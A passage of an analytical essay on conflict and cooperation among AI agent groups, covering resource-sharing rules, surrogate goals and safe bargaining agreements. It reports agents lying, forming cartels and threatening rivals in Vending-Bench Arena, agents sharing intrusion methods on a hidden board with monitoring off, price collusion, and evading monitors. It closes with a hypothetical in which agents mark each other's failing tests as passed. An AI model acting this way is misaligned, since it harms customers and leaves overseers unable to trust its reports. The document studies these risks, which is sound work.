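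Chen responds by pointing to the scripted histories, which acted as the kind of control that Muralidharan and colleagues ask for. Leakage does not easily explain why the reversed script led every model to favour outsiders.

Leakage also matters less for predicting behaviour than for explaining it. If the speed agents cancel the reliability group's bookings because they have read about Robbers Cave, the group still loses its bookings. Deployed agents learned from the same texts as simulated ones. The company needs to know whether its ordinary messages about test machines resemble those texts closely enough to set off the same behaviour. A simulation can't establish that if its prompt describes threats, tribes or revenge.

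Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no true society of AI agents exists yet, because one would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and large numbers of agents that interact over time. Existing simulations have only some of these. By this standard, seven agents requesting a resource are too few and too simple to represent a marketplace of thousands. But the standard would also exclude the software company, which has only ten agents, all built for one release, and a small simulation may be the right size for such a company.

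### What competitive training does

In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. It is also a simulation, but developers use it to test models before release, and it provides some of the clearest evidence about what makes agents ruthless.

According to Anderson, Anthropic added training on business tasks and training to resist manipulation by hostile agents. Claude then began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. When Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

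This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between different models, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. It doesn't show which of the two kinds of training was responsible, since Anthropic removed both. It also suggests caution about crediting greater capability when a model fights less than its predecessor, since the cause may be different training. Different training could be part of the reason that Opus 4.8 reached more truces in the turf war than earlier models did.

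The cartels show that competition doesn't always divide agents into fixed sides. Businesses that threatened each other could also gain by fixing prices together at their customers' expense. Each business was a single agent, so the test can't show whether competitive training makes team-mates more loyal.

Anderson expects developers to do more, and more complex, multi-agent training as they prepare agents for larger tasks. If some of that training is competitive, it may make agents more exploitative. Pressure to resist exploitation by other agents may also make them less willing to give up their goals when a person asks them to. Anderson also warns about training that rewards each agent for its own contribution to a joint task. Such agents could gain by claiming credit for others' work or by hiding their own work so that others can't claim it. If the software company's agents had learned to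 do this, the five reliability agents might compete with each other as well as with the speed group.

### Reports from real use

Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the turf war experiment, but in the best-documented incidents, agents worked together. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. One Claude agent split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

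In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared methods for breaking in on their hidden message board. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. This happened during tests for which OpenAI had turned off its monitoring, so it shows what agents did under unusually loose conditions. The agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck. Anderson predicts that as models improve, the agents that get stuck will be those with the most ambitious goals, and that these agents will be the most likely to recruit others. If so, more capable agents could form more dangerous alliances even if they fought less often.

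At the end of November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues likewise described the year's incidents as agents making contact through unapproved channels. They say copies of one model in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were "coordinating and interfering" through public code repositories. The interference may have been a form of conflict, but they give no sign that the copies had formed opposing groups.

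Neither Anderson nor Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a real case in which two groups of AI agents fought each other over a resource. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to announce that its own agents cancelled each other's jobs, and it may have recorded the damage as ordinary delays. Developers also rarely test for group conflict. Anderson found that, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in the reports developers publish with new models.

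Newer models seem less willing to attack in at least one realistic setting. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that when researchers replayed the situation, the original model began the attack 83% of the time and newer Claude models did so 0–13% of the time. But the target was a human-run project, and a model that won't attack a stranger's software might still cancel a rival agent's booking.

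More capable agents can also get more of a scarce resource without fighting. In Anthropic's Project Deal, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise, Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. Employees with stronger models got better outcomes, and those with weaker models did not notice that they had done worse. If the software company upgraded only the speed group, the reliability group might lose GPU-hours through negotiation, with no cancelled bookings in the logs.

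## Ways to prevent or end the fighting

The software company has a different remedy for each explanation. It can change how it divides the GPU-hours, what its agents see of one another, who resolves contradictory instructions, or what agreements the groups can make. Researchers have tried some of these remedies on AI agents, including histories of fair dealing, shared forums, a ruling agent and a way of making threats harmless. Quotas, auctions and most of the bargaining remedies are still proposals.

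### Dividing the GPU-hours

Buying 40 more GPU-hours is the simplest way to end the shortage. It should reduce attacks but may not end them, since the agents in Moroni and colleagues' simulated world still attacked in 2–3% of decisions when food was plentiful. The shortage would also return if the groups wanted more than 140 hours, and agents can nearly always think of another test to run.

If the company keeps its 100 hours, it needs a rule for dividing them. Suppose that 60 of the 70 hours the reliability group wants this week are for urgent tests, compared with 30 of the speed group's 70. The company could choose between three rules:

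- **Equal split:** each group gets 50 hours, and the scheduler rejects any booking beyond that.
- **Priority:** urgent tests go first. If they need more than 100 hours, the groups share the hours in proportion to their urgent requests. If they need fewer, the groups split the remainder evenly.
- **Tradable quotas:** each group starts with 50 hours and may sell some. In this case, the reliability group buys 10 hours now for 12 of its hours next week.

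| Rule | Reliability group's hours | Speed group's hours | Urgent hours left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Priority, both groups honest | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Priority, speed group calls all its tests urgent | 46 | 54 | 14 |
| Priority, both groups call all their tests urgent | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Tradable quotas | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Under the equal split, neither group can gain by arguing with the scheduler. But the speed group spends 20 hours on tests that could be run later, while the reliability group still has urgent tests to run.

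The priority rule works well if both groups are honest, but it gives the groups the most to fight over. The speed group gains 19 hours by exaggerating, and each group gains by disputing the other's claims. The company would need someone outside both groups to judge what is urgent.

Tradable quotas remove the groups' reason to exaggerate their needs, because a group that wants more hours has to buy them. The groups can still fight over the size of next month's quotas, and a group that mainly wants to finish ahead of its rival may refuse to sell. All three rules depend on a scheduler that stops either group from cancelling the other's bookings.

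An auction extends trading to many agents and resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) borrows a design from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents bid for computing power, data or priority slots. The result should pass the "envy test", meaning that no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency. The trade between the two software groups passes if the reliability group prefers its own 60 hours now and 38 next week, and the speed group prefers its own 40 and 62.

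Tomašev and colleagues did not test their auctions on agents, and they list several pitfalls. More capable agents may bid more skilfully, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal chances. People without an agent in the market have no say in the outcome. A fair rule can also lower total welfare below the highest possible level. For example, if an urgent GPU-hour is worth 2 points and any other hour is worth 1, the best use of the 100 hours is worth 190 points and the equal split is worth 180, which is 10 points less.

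In their paper on agent societies, Lee and colleagues suggest caps and priority queues for platforms where a few well-funded agents take most of a resource. They also warn that turn-taking can break down at scale if agents learn to get ahead by flooding the channel, as Anthropic's agents did when they requested a slot 30 times per second. Giving each job only one place in the queue, however often an agent asks, should remove the reward for repeated requests.

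### Giving agents a fair example to copy

If agents copy the favouritism they observe, the company can change what they observe. Chen's models showed little or no favouritism after reading a history in which everyone split points evenly. For the first few days of a project, the company could let the scheduler decide who helps whom, based only on urgency, so that the log starts with fair examples. This takes little effort and has direct experimental support, but the protection may not last, because GPT-6 Astra was even-handed when its peers were but favoured its own group after reading a history of favouritism.

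The company could also give agents a record of each individual's past actions. Most of the stronger models in Chen's experiments sided with an outsider who had been generous to them over a team-mate who had not. Tomašev and colleagues expect a reputation system to encourage good conduct if agents gain more in the long term from a good reputation than they gain immediately from cheating.

*CoopEval* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which past conduct can support cooperation: repetition, where the same agents keep meeting and remember how the other behaved, and reputation, where agents meet changing partners. Earlier experiments each tested only one mechanism, in one or two games, so they could not show which works best. *CoopEval* was designed to compare four kinds of mechanism across four games and six models.

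Records also have problems. Team-mates could give each other good ratings, so it is safer to record hours given and requests answered than opinions. Newcomers have no record, and Chen's agents judged them by their group. The company would also have to count help separately for each recipient's group, because Lee found favouritism that a total count of helpful acts would miss.

Other remedies address damage that has already happened. Chen's results suggest that a public reprimand works better than an apology when members of a group mistreat one of their own. Friendly contact between groups might help, but the evidence for AI agents is only a correlation. At Robbers Cave, hostility eased only after a series of tasks that needed both groups.

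### Telling agents about each other

To avoid fighting, agents with incompatible instructions may only need to know that the others exist and what their goals are. This remedy is plausible but untested, since no version of Anthropic's turf war experiment gave agents this information.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols. It says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Two of Anthropic's experiments included such a forum.

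In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Agents running Mythos Preview as a group specialised and found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (pieces of text). Agents working separately found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code assigned to both, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The agents in the group also shared a goal, so they had few conflicts to settle on the forum.

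In the other experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because the agents in each group stayed out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. All of these agents had a forum, so a forum alone is not enough to prevent conflicts.

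Keeping groups out of each other's files can be enough to prevent conflict. The software company could give each group its own copy of the test settings, so neither would have a reason to change the other's. This doesn't work when only one version can exist, as with the live backend in the turf war.

Someone then has to choose. The company could tell any agent that finds its work undone to stop, keep both versions and ask a person. This rule follows the best truces in the turf war, but waiting for an answer takes time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people often cannot supervise agents in real time when the agents make thousands of decisions in an instant. The company may therefore be tempted to put an agent in charge.

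### Agents that accepted a ruler

In *Leviathan*, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents would do the same. Its basic simulation had nine agents running on GPT-3.5, each with a little food and land. Every day, each agent ate one unit of food and could farm, trade, rob or donate.

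The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the stronger agent was more likely to win. Conceding made the robber its permanent superior, which could take its food or land at will and was expected to protect it from other robbers.

In all four runs of the basic version, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after this point across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings:

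| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The rules caused some of this change. Subordinates could not refuse a superior's robbery, so resistance was bound to fall. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it, so power could only become more concentrated. The fall in robbery is more informative. However, the researchers ran no version in which agents could not submit, so some of that fall may have come with time.

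The outcome also depended on the agents' memory and on how the model's responses were chosen. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to come under a single ruler, compared with 21 days in one basic run. When the researchers limited the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

A ruler can also bring peace without being fair. If a reliability agent ruled all ten software agents, the bookings might be safe, but the speed group's tests might always run last. The company is a better judge because it wants both reliability and speed.

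Since then, developers have usually appointed a leader rather than waiting for one to emerge. In some versions of the fantasy game, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. OpenAI has also trained agents to work under a coordinating agent. Anderson warns that agents are more likely to collude on a large scale if they readily drop their own task for a group's.

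Anderson also recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents come from a different family than the agents, because copies of one model tend to fail together. For the same reason, an agent that settles disputes may repeat the mistakes of the agents it judges if they are all copies of one model.

### One set of values or rules for several

The company could also remove the disagreement over priorities by telling all ten agents how many days of delay it would accept to fix a known bug, instead of telling one group to prioritise reliability and the other speed. The agents would then disagree only about facts, such as how long a fix will take.

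In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that this approach can work for AI in general. They argue that much thinking about AI safety assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that uncoerced rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree on a single ethics.

The axiom is attractive because it implies that disagreements are mistakes. If there is a correct answer, an AI that finds it would not depend on people's error-prone judgments, and rules that only manage disagreement would look fragile by comparison. Leibo and colleagues give the example of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

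They reply that many disagreements persist despite more education and information, and that trying to impose one answer can become coercive. They would rather assume that disagreement will last, and propose four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** AI systems get detailed information about the situation they are working in.
- **Community customisation:** communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
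- **Continual adaptation:** systems keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, share the decisions.

Polycentric governance is nearly the opposite of Dai and colleagues' single ruler. Leibo and colleagues think the fundamental danger is one party, human or AI, gaining overwhelming power. They compare their approach to a legislature, where opposing parties can pass laws without sharing values because they follow the same procedures.

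I think the best way to end a conflict depends mostly on who owns the agents. A company is entitled to decide how much delay a bug is worth, and a common standard would have settled the dispute over its test settings. Two companies that share a data centre have no such standard, so they need rules both can accept.

Even a single owner might not want ten identical agents. Anthropic warns that a system is more prone to sudden collapse if its agents all make the same bet. A group of agents that argues for reliability may also catch bugs that ten agents with balanced instructions would miss. Leibo and colleagues based their case on human societies and did not test it on AI agents.

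### Agreements that make fights less harmful

If fighting comes from failed bargaining, the company can help by enforcing any deal its groups make, though this doesn't help groups that cannot agree on one. The company can also give the groups a larger shared stake in the release, which leaves less to fight over.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a kind of agreement that two sides can reach without predicting who would win or agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement changes the negotiators' instructions so that neither side ends up worse off than it would have under the original instructions, however the negotiation goes.

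In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative who can demand the desert or yield it. By default, both representatives bring armies, so if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can instead agree to send representatives without armies, but instruct them to treat a clash of demands as though it were as bad as a war. The pairs of numbers in the table are the payoffs to the two countries:

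| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| The first demands and the second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| The first yields and the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices and clash equally often, but the clashes no longer cause a war. If each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash in one case out of 16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded.

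The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes another version in its April 2026 research agenda. Agents bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war. The software groups could fight over a copy of the scheduler and divide the real GPU-hours according to the result. If a real fight would use up 20 hours, this would save all 20. But the groups would still have a reason to spend agent-hours preparing for the simulated fight.

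Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that more such agreements become possible if the sides can make payments. In one scheme, two groups write down their demands instead of acting on them. Suppose acting on clashing demands would leave each group with −9 points, while any other outcome would give them a total of 6. If the written demands clash, the groups choose an outcome worth 6 in total but pay 24 points to an outsider, so each still ends up with −9.

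The outsider pays the groups in advance for the chance of receiving those 24 points. If each group makes its demand one time in six, they clash one time in 36, so the chance is worth two-thirds of a point. The groups keep this payment whether or not they clash, so they have as much reason to avoid a clash as before.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Safe improvements were much more common when the players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other.

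### Threats that hurt nobody

Researchers have tested surrogate goals, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, on language models. A surrogate goal is an extra concern given to an agent to draw threats away from what its owner values. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless the business's agent gives up a market. If the agent cares just as much about stopping the rival from burning $100, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. The business then loses nothing if its agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat.

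In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making a model respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an equally costly ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat. Explaining this surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly, and training the model on examples worked best.

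A method with three separate prompts came close. The first prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second asked it to rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and the third asked whether to give in, without mentioning surrogate goals. This method also had fewer side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% after training.

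The experiment used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. It did not test whether rivals would switch to the harmless threat. Rivals would have to believe that the agent cared about both threats equally, and even then they would have no particular reason to prefer the harmless one. In the software company, burning resources isn't harmless, because the release would suffer if the speed group carried out its threat to waste its own GPU-hours.

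Safe agreements can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to make harmless, because an agent that expects a failed negotiation to do little harm may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects other agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. Agents may also commit to incompatible demands before they have considered a safer alternative. The Center reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these agreements, so developers cannot assume that agents will find them on their own.

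### The cost of easier communication

Agents that can talk and make deals may use that ability against the people they serve. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, avoiding a price war at their customers' expense. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

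Agents that lost their private channel still colluded, using a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Communication also does not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

Anderson expects developers to struggle to train agents that cooperate without colluding. Anderson thinks adding another model to catch bad behaviour won't be enough, because as long as collusion earns high rewards, agents will be under pressure to collude more subtly or work together to hide it.

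After the software company's groups make peace, they could agree to mark each other's failing tests as passed. The scheduler's log would show no conflict, so the company would have to rerun some of the tests itself to discover the false results.
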